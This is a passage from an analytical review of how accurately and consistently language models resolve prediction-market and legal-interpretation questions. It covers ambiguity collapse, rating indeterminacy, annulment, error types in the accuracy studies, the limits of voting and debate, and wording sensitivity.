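Even with a better measure, we would still be assuming that each case has one correct answer. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) question that assumption in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*. In what they call "ambiguity collapse", a model picks one of a term's several legitimate interpretations and so bypasses the ways people normally argue about meaning. Their definition covers vague words and words with several senses, but not words whose context makes one sense clearly right.

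Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, an American federal judge, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. They point out that this assumes there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics doubt the model's ability, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the question may have no single correct answer, in which case a better model would not help.

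They divide the possible harms into three levels:

| Level | Harm | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Deliberative closure | People stop weighing the alternatives themselves |
| Process | Pedagogical erosion | People lose the skills they would have gained by working through a hard case |
| Process | Displacement of interpretive authority | Power over meaning moves from accountable people to those who build and deploy models |
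| Output | Epistemic narrowing | Other readings, or the fact that a case is borderline, drop out of sight |
| Output | Normative smuggling | The model's value judgment looks like a neutral application of the rule |
| Ecosystem | Interpretive lock-in | An early reading becomes the default |
| Ecosystem | Monoculture | Different models all settle a term in the same way |
| Ecosystem | Breakdown of shared meaning | Groups use one word in different senses, or lose a useful vagueness that let them cooperate |
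| Ecosystem | Diminished tolerance for ambiguity | Society gets worse at living with open questions |

The loss of the borderline label, the hidden value judgment and the shift in authority matter most to someone resolving a contract. Traders have an interest in knowing whether they lost on the facts or because the resolver picked one of two reasonable readings, but they don't need a settlement system to teach them patience with open questions.

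Applied to resolution, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some criteria have more than one legitimate reading in a given case.
2. Choosing between those readings requires a judgment about purposes or values, which the text does not supply.
3. People have practices that make such choices acceptable: a known person decides, gives reasons and can face an appeal.
4. A model tends to return one confident answer without those practices.
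5. Its ruling therefore conceals a choice that somebody should have made openly.

Some philosophers would reject the starting point. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard legal cases almost always have a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. On his view, a resolver can find that answer only by arguing about the purpose of the rule. Timothy Williamson argues in *Vagueness* (1994) that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can know. If he is right, one side was correct about Zelenskyy's suit, but no resolver could have known which. Neither view justifies a verdict without reasons, so a weaker form of the argument still holds. Gur-Arieh and colleagues set aside the debate over whether legal meaning is ever fully determinate.

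The comparison with human practices is easier to challenge. Gur-Arieh and colleagues are thinking of judges who sign their opinions and can be overruled, but most UMA voters are anonymous and their votes are weighted by wealth. A model that publishes its reasoning could be easier to scrutinise than that vote. The concern about scale still applies, because a platform could use one cheap model for thousands of contracts and repeat the same questionable reading in all of them.

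Agreement between models would not remove the worry. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which He and colleagues had a panel of models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed on 85% of the scenarios about what counts as humanity's benefit. He and colleagues treat the disagreement as a defect and propose tighter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take it as a sign that reasonable people can differ, and they think unanimity might be worse because it would make a contested reading look like the only one.

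A resolver still has to answer, because the money stays locked up until somebody rules, and listing interpretations doesn't settle who should receive it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one reading to be useful, and object only where the choice causes one of the harms they list. They also note that courts sometimes "decide not to decide", for example by ruling that a case was brought too early, or decide the dispute before them as narrowly as possible.

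This reply justifies choosing a reading, but not concealing the choice. A model could state the competing readings and the result under each, then say which reading it adopts and why. The parties would still get a ruling, and anyone reviewing it would know which choice to examine.

### When more than one label is defensible

To test whether a model can stand in for human judges, evaluators usually ask several people to label each item, treat the most common label as correct and count how often the model matches it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that this method can lead evaluators to choose the wrong model. "Rating indeterminacy" means that a single rater may consider several labels reasonable for the same item, which differs from disagreement between raters who are each sure of one answer.

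The trouble starts when the instructions allow only one label, which Guerdan and colleagues call forced choice. They contrast it with a "response set", in which the rater marks every label that could reasonably apply. Suppose 40% of raters think only "yes" is reasonable, 30% think only "no" is, and 30% accept both. If those who accept both split evenly when they have to choose, the share answering "yes" is:

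0.40 + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.55

When people must choose "yes" or "no", a result of 55% "yes" could come from a group in which 55% accept only "yes" and 45% accept only "no". It could also come from a group in which everyone accepts both answers and 55% happen to pick "yes". The percentage alone therefore doesn't show whether the group is sharply divided or thinks the question is open. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in general, evaluators can recover response sets (the answers each person considers reasonable) from forced choices only if the options and instructions cover every combination of reasonable answers.

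A small example shows how this misranks models. In a set of ten contracts, six have a clear answer and four could reasonably be answered "yes" or "no". A human panel recognises that the four are open but picks "no" each time when it must choose. Model A gets one clear contract wrong and rates "no" as the only reasonable answer to the four open ones. Model B gets every clear contract right and rates both answers to the open ones as reasonable, but picks "yes" when it must choose.

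| | Clear contracts right | Matches on open contracts, forced choice | Total, forced choice | Total, response sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Model B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Under forced choice, A easily beats B. But A made the only real mistake and did not identify four contracts as open, while B assessed every case as the panel did. B lost because it broke ties differently. A platform that sends open cases to a person would do much better with B.

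Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 rating tasks with 9 commercial models. Models chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by comparing response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, which tested eight models, Mistral Small ranked first on a toxic-comment task by response sets but seventh under forced choice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice, although its decisions were 30% less consistent with people's.

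These rankings rest partly on an assumption about which other labels people would have accepted, because the existing datasets contained only their forced choices. The researchers tried a range of values for the share of people who gave a negative label but would also have accepted the positive one, guided by how the models behaved when asked for both forced choices and response sets. The best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets until that share reached about 20% to 30%. On some tasks both methods chose the same model. The study therefore shows that misranking can be severe, but not how often it is severe in practice.

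Evaluators can fix this fairly easily by adding a "maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If they already have a large set of forced choices, they can collect both kinds of answer for about 100 items and use those to estimate the rest, which worked almost as well as having complete data.

Wen and colleagues' agreement rate has the same weakness, because each UMA result records a single answer. That answer doesn't show whether voters thought the alternative was unreasonable or only slightly less persuasive.

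### Annulment as a ruling

For a resolver, the nearest equivalent to "maybe" is annulment, which is a decision that the question has no valid answer. A "no" means that the criterion was not met, and escalation means that somebody else should decide. *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026) notes that "too early" only resets the question.

A Kalshi market from April 2026 looks like a good candidate for annulment. Its title was "What will be the top AI model this month?", and one contract would resolve "yes" if a version of Claude was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10 a.m. on 30 April, but the rule did not name a leaderboard. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026), which tested an automated trader, excluded the market and reported contacting Kalshi about contracts of this kind.

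Annulment might still have been the wrong ruling. The model's name appeared in the contract as "claude-opus-4-6-thinking", which looks like an entry copied from a particular leaderboard. If traders all knew which leaderboard, their shared intention would fill the gap in the rule. A resolver should therefore check the other standards before annulling. The case for annulment is strong when the facts are known, the parties had no common understanding, ordinary readers are divided and the contract has no default. Models have so far tended not to give this ruling, even where it is available.

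Annulment is less neutral than it sounds, because whoever would have won loses the winnings and the market can't always refund everyone in full. Refunding a simple bet between two people is easy, but it gets harder when contracts change hands. Suppose Alice buys "yes" for 30 cents and Bob buys "no" for 70, so the market holds $1. Alice then sells her contract to Carol for 80 cents. Carol and Bob have paid a total of $1.50, but the market still holds only $1. It could refund both of them in full only by taking back Alice's 50-cent profit or finding the money elsewhere.

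Polymarket's 50–50 rule avoids this problem by paying Carol and Bob 50 cents each. Carol loses 30 cents, Bob loses 20 and Alice keeps her profit. But the rule gives anyone holding a contract worth less than 50 cents a reason to argue that a clear question is unclear, so a resolver should be as wary of their arguments as of anyone else's. Traders who bought a contract to protect themselves against an event also get only half the protection they paid for if the event happens and the question is resolved 50–50.

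Even the possibility of annulment changes what a price means. Suppose traders think there is a 10% chance that a question will end in a 50–50 payout and that, if it doesn't, "yes" has a 90% chance. A "yes" contract is then worth:

(0.9 × $1 × 0.9) + (0.1 × $0.50) = $0.86

Someone who reads the price as the chance of the event will underestimate that chance by four percentage points. For unlikely events, they will overestimate it, because the 50-cent payout raises the price.

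In tests and benchmarks, annulment usually means dropping the item. In the example with ten contracts, dropping the four open ones leaves Model A with five out of six and Model B with six out of six, which ranks them correctly. However, evaluators then no longer learn whether either model can recognise an open case.

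## How often models resolve questions correctly, and how they go wrong

Most prediction-market questions are never disputed, so Wen and colleagues' results on disputed markets are a poor guide to a model's accuracy on ordinary questions. In four other tests that used mostly ordinary questions, accuracy was between 78% and 96%, but the tests differed in which questions they included, how the models searched for evidence and what counted as an error.

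### Accuracy on ordinary questions

The earliest of these tests comes from Chainlink, which sells oracle services and so has an interest in a good result. *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* (Vass, Ward and Zintus-art, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to resolve 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading. The program rewrote each question with explicit dates, searched the web, collected the full text of the pages it found and had the model work out the answer. Its answers matched Polymarket's results 89.3% of the time overall, with 99.7% on sports, 85.0% on cryptocurrency and 84.3% on politics.

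The overall figure therefore depends heavily on the share of sports questions in a test. If those three subjects made up the whole sample, about three in ten outcomes were sports. If six in ten had been sports, the same program would have scored about 94%. Kota adds that heavily traded markets get more press coverage than most, and that the researchers did not rule out that GPT-4o had learned some of the results in training.

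UMA has published conflicting accuracy figures for its Optimistic Truth Bot. *UMA's AI Experiment* (2025) reports about 78% across all types of market, after more than 3,000 markets, but also gives figures of 95% and "upwards of 90%". The 95% leaves out markets that resolved as 50–50 or "too early". UMA says the gap arises because the bot avoids giving a yes or no that it cannot fully defend. If every market left out of the 95% counted as an error in the 78%, the higher figure covers about 82% of the markets (0.78 / 0.95). A prototype built about a year earlier was 60% accurate, according to UMA's *AI Is Helping Us Find the Truth. Here’s How* (2025).

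The bot also gets help from people. A checking stage flags an answer as unsafe if Polymarket's price implies at least an 85% chance of the opposite outcome (UMA, 2025, *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot*). Prices close to resolution usually reflect what traders already know, so some of the bot's accuracy comes from the traders. The bot also starts work only after a human has proposed an answer, which suggests that the evidence exists.

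The highest accuracy comes from FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had models write 1,499 questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. Three agents ran on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, one with a different prompt from the other two, and each could search the web over several steps. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, broke the tie. It sided with the Gemini majority 74% of the time.

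A human expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions and found four errors. Two were wrong answers, one in each direction, and two were questions that the system should have annulled. From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

However, their questions were unusually clear-cut. The researchers started with 14,073 drafts and kept only those that other models had given top marks for quality, clarity and ease of automatic resolution. Always answering "no" would also have been right about 71% of the time.

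Kota's 1,189 Kalshi questions had not been filtered in that way. For each question, he gave three models the same evidence. DeepSeek V3 answered 82.42% correctly, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B 81.24% and an OpenAI model 82.34%. It is unclear which OpenAI model he used, because the thesis has GPT-5 nano in the text and GPT-4o in the results tables. A majority vote of the three reached 82.93%, and a vote weighted by the models' stated confidence reached 83.43%. Always answering "no" would have been correct 59% of the time.

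Kota calls the weighted vote a statistically significant improvement over DeepSeek, the best single model. The vote resolved 12 more questions correctly, but his reported significance tests compare his group methods with each other, not with DeepSeek alone.

| Test | Models | Questions | Correct | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vass and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,660 heavily traded Polymarket outcomes | 89.3% | Polymarket's result |
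| UMA | Search service plus custom code | Over 3,000 live markets | 78%, or 95% counting only "yes" and "no" results | UMA's result |
| Bosse and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 checked, out of 1,499 | 96% | One human expert |
| Kota | DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and an OpenAI model | 1,189 Kalshi questions | 82.93% by majority | Kalshi's result |

UMA compares its bot with human proposers, whose answers go undisputed 98.2% of the time. An undisputed answer can still be wrong if nobody posts a bond to challenge it, so this figure isn't an accuracy rate. None of the four tests had people resolve the same questions under the same conditions as the models, so the tests don't show how model accuracy compares with human accuracy.

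### Easy and hard subjects

Accuracy in Kota's test varied widely by subject. The table shows the majority vote's accuracy for every subject with at least 20 questions. "Mentions" are questions about whether someone will say a particular word.

| Subject | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Financials | 30 | 93.3% |
| Sports | 269 | 91.4% |
| Elections | 80 | 91.3% |
| Entertainment | 230 | 87.8% |
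| World | 29 | 86.2% |
| Mentions | 52 | 80.8% |
| Politics | 311 | 79.1% |
| Climate and weather | 27 | 74.1% |
| Economics | 21 | 66.7% |
| Crypto | 59 | 62.7% |
| Companies | 50 | 58.0% |

The smaller groups are imprecise. With 50 questions about companies, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Much of the difficulty with cryptocurrency questions seems to come from using a general web search to find prices. Kota suggests that ambiguous criteria are part of the reason for the low score, but his example, whether a token will reach a certain price by a certain date, is not very ambiguous. The answer is a number in a database, and a web search may return forecasts, commentary or the price on a neighbouring day. UMA's bot handles such questions by writing a short program that gets the price from an exchange, and it was right 99.3% of the time on sports and asset prices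 together. Kota himself recommends connecting a resolver to a price service.

Questions about counts or the order of events are harder to fix this way. Vass and colleagues found that their system struggled to determine whether Elon Musk had tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, and whether an interest rate rise came before or after a GDP report. Journalists rarely count tweets or record the exact order of two announcements, so a model has to piece the answer together from several pages. Rewriting the questions with explicit dates helped, although the researchers don't say by how much.

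UMA's bot had similar trouble with a question about how often Donald Trump would say "steel mill" at a rally. It had to find the right recording, get a usable transcript and count the mentions. On "mention markets" like this one, it was right 72% of the time, even excluding those that resolved as "too early".

### Missing evidence and silence

Kota read wrong answers to find their causes and defined five types of error. He gives an example question for four of them; the fifth arises only when models debate. He does not report how common each type was.

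Some errors occur because the documents given to the model lack the necessary information. One question asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode in the 51st season of *Saturday Night Live*. He did, but none of the ten documents in the packet mentioned him. All three models were given several credible lists of hosts without his name and answered "no". This error is hard to detect because the packet looked thorough and the reasoning was sound.

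A related error is to treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. Another question was whether the S&P 500, an index of US share prices, would rise above 6,699.99 between March 2025 and January 2026. It did, but the search had returned only forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly noted that a forecast cannot show that the index passed that level. They then answered "no", although the packet contained no evidence from that period.

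A lack of search results can be good evidence that something didn't happen. Bosse and colleagues give the example of an American attack on Greenland, which everyone would hear about. They contrast this with a question on whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list under certain orders. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they relied on a lack of search results, when the answer was in a government database. The agents also had trouble with sites that require filling in a form or clicking to load data, and with finding specific figures in long PDF documents.

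How much silence proves depends on how likely a search would be to find the event if it had happened. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of having happened and a search returns nothing. If the search would find a real event with probability r, and never reports a false one, the remaining chance that it happened is:

0.3 × (1 − r) / (0.3 × (1 − r) + 0.7)

For a major news event, with r at 99%, the chance falls to 0.4%, so answering "no" is safe. For an obscure regulatory step, with r at 30%, it falls only to 23%, so a resolver that answers "no" in such cases will be wrong almost a quarter of the time.

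### Invented readings and shared caution

Models can also misread a clear rule. Kota's example is a question on whether "Star" would appear on a Taylor Swift album. The criteria covered how to match words in the lyrics, but one model treated the question as being about a performer called Star and answered "no" with 75% confidence. The other two interpreted the question correctly but wrongly reported that the word was not in the lyrics. Kota attributes this to the models not fully processing their sources. The packets contained only extracts, though, so the relevant line may have been missing.

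In the last example, all three models were too cautious in the same way. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. According to the packet, the House of Representatives' version would cut about $625 billion, and the Senate's would cut over $200 billion more. The models judged that the total would probably reach the threshold, but answered "no" because no source confirmed that a bill had become law.

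Kota describes this as a bias, since the evidence was present and every model misread it. But the packet did not confirm that a bill had become law, the one fact the rule required. The models correctly identified this gap but wrongly treated "not confirmed" as "no", much as they had with the S&P 500. Kota's design gave them no third answer.

In all four examples, the models returned "no" when the correct answer was "yes". Kota doesn't report whether the other errors also tended towards "no". If they did, a market that used such a resolver would favour traders who hold "no", especially on obscure events, and traders would probably notice.

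### Reluctance to annul

Bosse and colleagues' expert decided that three of the 100 questions had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the sources that the criteria allowed did not publish the figures needed for the other two. The system annulled one of the three questions and gave definite answers to the remaining two.

The system annulled only five of the 1,499 questions. The researchers estimate that between 16 and 126 (1.1% to 8.4%) needed annulment. Even at the low end of that range, the system missed more than two-thirds of them.

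All five annulments came from Opus. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions, which the researchers attribute to a habit of accepting search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed the source. Opus received only the questions on which the Gemini agents disagreed, so it had no chance to annul an unanswerable question when they all gave the same answer.

The instructions may also have contributed to the lack of annulments. The prompt's only choices were "yes" and "no", although it mentioned annulment as something a losing bettor might argue for and as a possible weakness in the model's answer. Kota's prompt instructed models to use their best judgment if the evidence was ambiguous, and the software accepted only the same two answers. A model that never annuls under these conditions might do so if annulment were clearly offered as a choice.

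Other developers let the model leave a question unresolved. Under the prompt in *CruxBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems discover information, a model must mark a question as unresolvable if the criteria are unclear, the evidence is missing or conflicting sources cannot be reconciled. It may not guess or infer. With that prompt, the model would probably have marked the Medicaid question as unresolvable instead of wrongly answering "no". The prompt alone doesn't show how often models follow it correctly.

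Strict rules can make a model too reluctant to answer. UMA's bot can return "50-50" or "too early", and its checking stage defaults to "too early" after four failed attempts. This caution partly explains its lower overall accuracy. In a live market, declining too often causes a delay, while failing to annul a market that should be annulled pays money to the wrong people.

Kota proposes, but did not test, adding a third answer for insufficient evidence. He expects this to expose some cases where all three models confidently agree on a wrong answer, because one or two of them might choose the third answer instead.

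### Errors over ambiguity

A careful reader with the right documents would have easily answered all four of Kota's examples, so none was a borderline case. Better search would therefore prevent many of these errors, and a clearer reading of the rule most of the rest.

It would not have helped with a Kalshi market on whether a Netflix executive would say "Warner Bros" during an earnings call in January 2026. The executive said "Warner Brothers", and Kalshi resolved the market "no", according to The Paypers' *Kalshi builds internal AI agent for its contracts* (2026). People could agree on what the executive said and still disagree about whether "Brothers" counts as "Bros". Kota took Kalshi's rulings as correct, so if he had included this market, he would have counted a model's "yes" as an error.

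The four tests do not separate the two kinds of error. Bosse and colleagues tried to remove ambiguous questions beforehand, and the other three tests mixed clear and ambiguous questions without labelling them. The accuracy figures therefore mostly measure how well a system finds facts and applies reasonably clear rules, and none of the tests gives an error rate for ambiguous criteria.

Wen and colleagues' study of disputed markets does not fill that gap, because a market can be disputed without being ambiguous. UMA says that more than 80% of its disputes are about whether someone proposed an answer too early. If the same share applied to the 259 markets in the study, at most about 52 would have involved a disagreement over the answer itself.

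### Why three models did little better than one

Using several models looks like an obvious way to reduce errors. If each of three judges is right with probability p and their errors are independent, a majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote should be right about 91% of the time, according to Condorcet's jury theorem. Kota's three models together were right only 82.93% of the time, half a percentage point more than the best of them alone.

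The theorem fails here because the models tended to get the same questions wrong. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about 7 of the 1,189 questions. They were all wrong on 114, more than half of the majority vote's 203 errors. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with 19% overall. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that both err on exactly the same questions.

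Kota suggests that models inherit similar blind spots from overlapping training data. That might explain why DeepSeek and Llama, both open-weight models, had the highest correlation. Vass and colleagues have the same worry and doubt that a consensus of models is enough to remove shared biases.

The test's design probably contributed as well, because all three models read the same packet, so a missing document could mislead all of them at once, as it did with Glen Powell. Their errors might look less alike if each model ran its own search. Measuring the effect would require running the same questions with a shared packet and with separate searches.

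Voting can also discard a correct answer. On the 80 election questions, the best single model was right 95.0% of the time and the majority vote 91.3%, a difference of three questions. Kota found that the other two models had sometimes outvoted a model that was right. He suggests giving more weight to the model that has done best on a subject, but with so few questions, its lead may be due to chance.

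### Whether debate spreads errors

Kota also had the three models debate. Each gave a first answer, read the other two models' answers and reasoning with the model names removed, and then gave a final answer. The prompt told them to change their answers only if they found a specific error in their own reasoning. The majority final answer decided the question.

This design answered 76.11% of the questions correctly, fewer than any of the models did alone. Kota attributes the drop to what he calls persuasive error propagation, in which one model's confident wrong answer leads another to abandon a correct one. He contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Du and colleagues, in which debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. He argues that a persuasive reading of unclear evidence is harder to refute than a calculation, whose steps can be checked.

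His own tables contradict this plausible explanation. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers after reading each other's reasoning. They changed 45 answers from correct to wrong and 43 from wrong to correct, a net loss of two correct answers. The debate design got 81 fewer questions right than the voting design. Even if each of the 45 harmful changes had made the design get a different question wrong, and none of the other changes had helped, they would account for little more than half of that gap.

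Most of the gap appears among questions on which the models agreed before the debate began:

| | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with three matching first answers | 978 | 1,002 |
| Correct among these | 88.34% | 80.24% |
| Wrong among these | 114 | 198 |
| Correct across all 1,189 questions | 986 | 905 |

The final answers support the same conclusion. They imply that each model was right on about 75% or 76% of the questions in the debate design before any model had seen another's reasoning. The same models scored 81% or 82% when working alone.

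Something else must have differed between the two runs. The prompts in Kota's appendix differ, although he describes the first round of the debate as identical to the voting design. The debate prompt told models to answer "based only on the evidence provided", and the voting prompt left out "only". The extra word may have made the models less willing to infer an outcome from incomplete evidence, but the thesis does not test that. The confusion over which OpenAI model he used cannot explain the drop, because DeepSeek and Llama got worse too.

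Kota also reports that the debate hurt the OpenAI model's answers most, with 26 harmful changes and 16 helpful ones, but improved DeepSeek's, with 3 harmful changes and 9 helpful ones. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance. His figures are better evidence that the debate changed very little than that it did harm. A proper test would start both methods from the same first answers, so that any difference had to come from the debate.

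### Newer models

The newest models in these tests are Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025. No published study appears to measure how accurately models from late 2026 resolve questions.

According to The Paypers, one Kalshi employee enters a market's outcome, a second determines it independently, and an internal agent called Harrison, built on Anthropic's Claude, checks whether both match its own suggested answer. Kalshi could use these checks to calculate how often Harrison agrees with its employees across thousands of markets, but The Paypers does not report a rate.

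Newer models will probably make fewer errors of fact, since even models released within weeks of each other differed noticeably in how they checked their sources. Bosse and colleagues asked, for example, whether the US Department of Transportation would list any new road-safety grants on its website between 15 October and 31 December 2025. Gemini checked the current page, saw that its "last updated" date fell within the period and answered. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that the current page could not settle the question or found copies from the right dates in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

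## Whether a model reads the same words the same way twice

A model that finds every relevant document still has to interpret the criterion. If its interpretation changes when someone reruns the model or rephrases the question, traders could win or lose money by chance. Most evidence on this comes from law, where judges and scholars have tried using chatbots to work out what contracts and statutes mean.

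### Asking a chatbot what a word means

In a 2024 concurring opinion, Judge Kevin Newsom described asking ChatGPT about "landscaping". *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) quotes his reasoning that models could usefully predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads.

In a second case that year, the court had to decide whether "physically restrained" covers threatening someone with a gun, and he asked models about the phrase. He entered the same prompt into Claude twice and got slightly different answers, according to United Policyholders' *AI and Insurance Policy Interpretation After Snell v. United Specialty*. His second opinion gave models a more modest role, as a supplement to dictionaries and other traditional tools. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) describes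 reactions to the two opinions, from enthusiasm to scepticism.

Arbel and Hoffman (2023), in *Generative Interpretation*, make a broader case for the practice, proposing that courts use models to predict what the parties to a contract would have said it meant. Their opening example comes from Hurricane Katrina, when insurers refused to pay for damage caused by a "flood". Policyholders argued that the word did not cover water let in by human negligence. The appeals court consulted four dictionaries, an encyclopedia and two treatises, then ruled that "flood" did cover such water.

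Arbel and Hoffman used embeddings, which turn a passage into a list of numbers so that passages with related meanings get similar lists. They measured how far the policy's flood wording was from phrases naming different causes of a flood, using ten models because they had found the method fragile. Rainfall and storms were close to the policy's wording, and a nonsense cause, joy, was further away. The distances seemed to depend on how typical a cause was and not on whether it was natural, which Arbel and Hoffman took as support for the court.

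They concede that the numbers cannot show how close is close enough. They argue mainly that the method is cheap and that anyone can repeat it, whereas a judge can choose among dictionaries to justify a result. That advantage over a judge depends on the method giving the same answer when repeated.

### Three kinds of consistency

A model's rulings can be consistent in three different ways:

| Consistency across | What stays the same | What changes |
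|---|---|---|
| Runs | The model and the exact text | Only the run |
| Wordings | The model and the case | How someone phrases the question |
| Models | The exact text | The model |

A model can do well across runs and badly across wordings because of how it produces an answer. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the pick. If the only options are "yes" and "no", and "yes" has probability p at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is:

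p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose p is 55%. At a temperature of 0.2 the model answers "yes" 73% of the time, and at 0.05 it does so 98% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the more likely token, so the model should answer "yes" on every run, even though p is still only 55%. If a small change in wording lowers p to 45%, the model will answer "no" on every run.

An operator can therefore make a model more consistent across runs just by lowering the temperature. No equivalent setting makes it consistent across wordings.

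### The same question twenty times

Wen and colleagues ran each model three times on disputed Polymarket questions, and most models usually gave the same answer each time. But three runs will miss a lot of variation. If a model gives its usual answer 95% of the time, three runs have only a 14% chance of including a different answer, while twenty runs have a 64% chance.

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) used 500 cases in which a panel of US federal appeals judges had split over who should win. OpenAI's o1 summarised each case in five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each side's best arguments. It also changed the names, because the models being tested had probably seen the original opinions in training. Each model then had to say which party should win, twenty times per case, at a temperature of zero.

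| Model | Cases where its answer changed | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

In theory, none of the answers should have changed at that temperature. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme cannot examine the companies' systems, but they suggest rounding is one cause. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and a model that writes out its reasoning may then reason differently from that point on.

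These rates probably overstate the problem for most contracts, because the researchers chose cases that had divided judges. They also counted a case as unstable if even one answer in twenty changed. GPT-4o and Gemini had many cases just below full consistency, where a majority of several runs would nearly always give the same ruling. All three models date from 2024. The researchers also tried o1 on 50 of the questions, and its answer changed on 14 of them, although o1 runs only at a temperature of 1.

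The three models mostly changed their answers on different cases. All three changed their answers on 24 of the 500 cases, compared with about 11 or 12 expected if the changes had been unrelated across models. An answer that changes between runs is therefore weak evidence that the case is unusually close.

The models also agreed with each other in 70% to 79% of comparisons, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the summaries may have been slanted toward one side, or that similar training data led the models to similar answers. If either is true, agreement between models is weak evidence that their ruling is right.

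### The same question in nine wordings

Purushothama and colleagues tested 15 models on 138 short insurance disputes. In one of them, a policy covers water damage from a sudden flow from an "internal source". The policyholder, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks and leaks. The researchers asked each model whether the policy covered the loss as ordinary English speakers would understand the key term. They put the question in nine ways, including these:

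- Is she covered, yes or no?
- Is she covered, no or yes?
- Is she not covered, yes or no?
- Do you disagree with the statement that she is not covered?
- Which is right: A, she is covered, or B, she is not covered?

A consistent reader would reach the same conclusion however the question was worded, even if that meant answering "yes" to one wording and "no" to another. Only nine of 2,070 combinations of model and dispute produced the same conclusion under all nine wordings. For Llama 70B, changing "do you agree that she is covered" to "do you agree that she is not covered" shifted the share of "covered" rulings by more than 40 percentage points.

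Some models seem to have barely used the facts. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 disputes. A model that always said "yes" and always picked option A would split five to four across the nine wordings, with five rulings of "covered" and four of "not covered". The smallest instruction-tuned Llama also split five to four on 129 disputes.

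GPT-4 did much better than the total suggests. In 125 disputes (91%), it reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings. The wording with two negatives, which people also find hard, shifted its probabilities most. The human participants did not see all nine versions, so the study does not show how often people would have contradicted themselves.

The researchers mostly chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, because they wanted to test Newsom's idea that reading a huge amount of text is enough. They also looked only at the first token of each answer, so the models could not reason before answering. A resolver built on a recent model differs in both respects. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and colleagues found GPT-5 fairly robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering.

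The legal scholar Jonathan Choi reached a similar conclusion about older models in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that rulings were highly sensitive to wording across different models and ways of extracting an answer. They add that some paraphrases changed the wording substantially. Part of the variation may therefore reflect differences in meaning.

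Because a model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, someone with a stake in the result can rewrite the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. Purushothama and colleagues call this "prompt shopping". A platform can prevent it by fixing the prompt before any dispute, but the ruling may still depend on the wording the platform chose.

### Whether models read as ordinary people do

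A perfectly consistent model could still read words differently from most people. To check for this, Purushothama and colleagues compared their models with an earlier survey of more than 1,300 native English speakers, in which about 30 people judged each dispute.

GPT-4 came closest to people's answers, and how strongly it favoured "covered" explained 60% of the variation in how many people chose that answer. With the best-performing cut-off for turning its probabilities into rulings, it matched the majority in 83% of disputes. Always ruling "covered" would have matched 61%, so GPT-4 closed a little over half the gap to a perfect score. It strongly favoured covering the sculptor's paint damage, but only 17% of people agreed.

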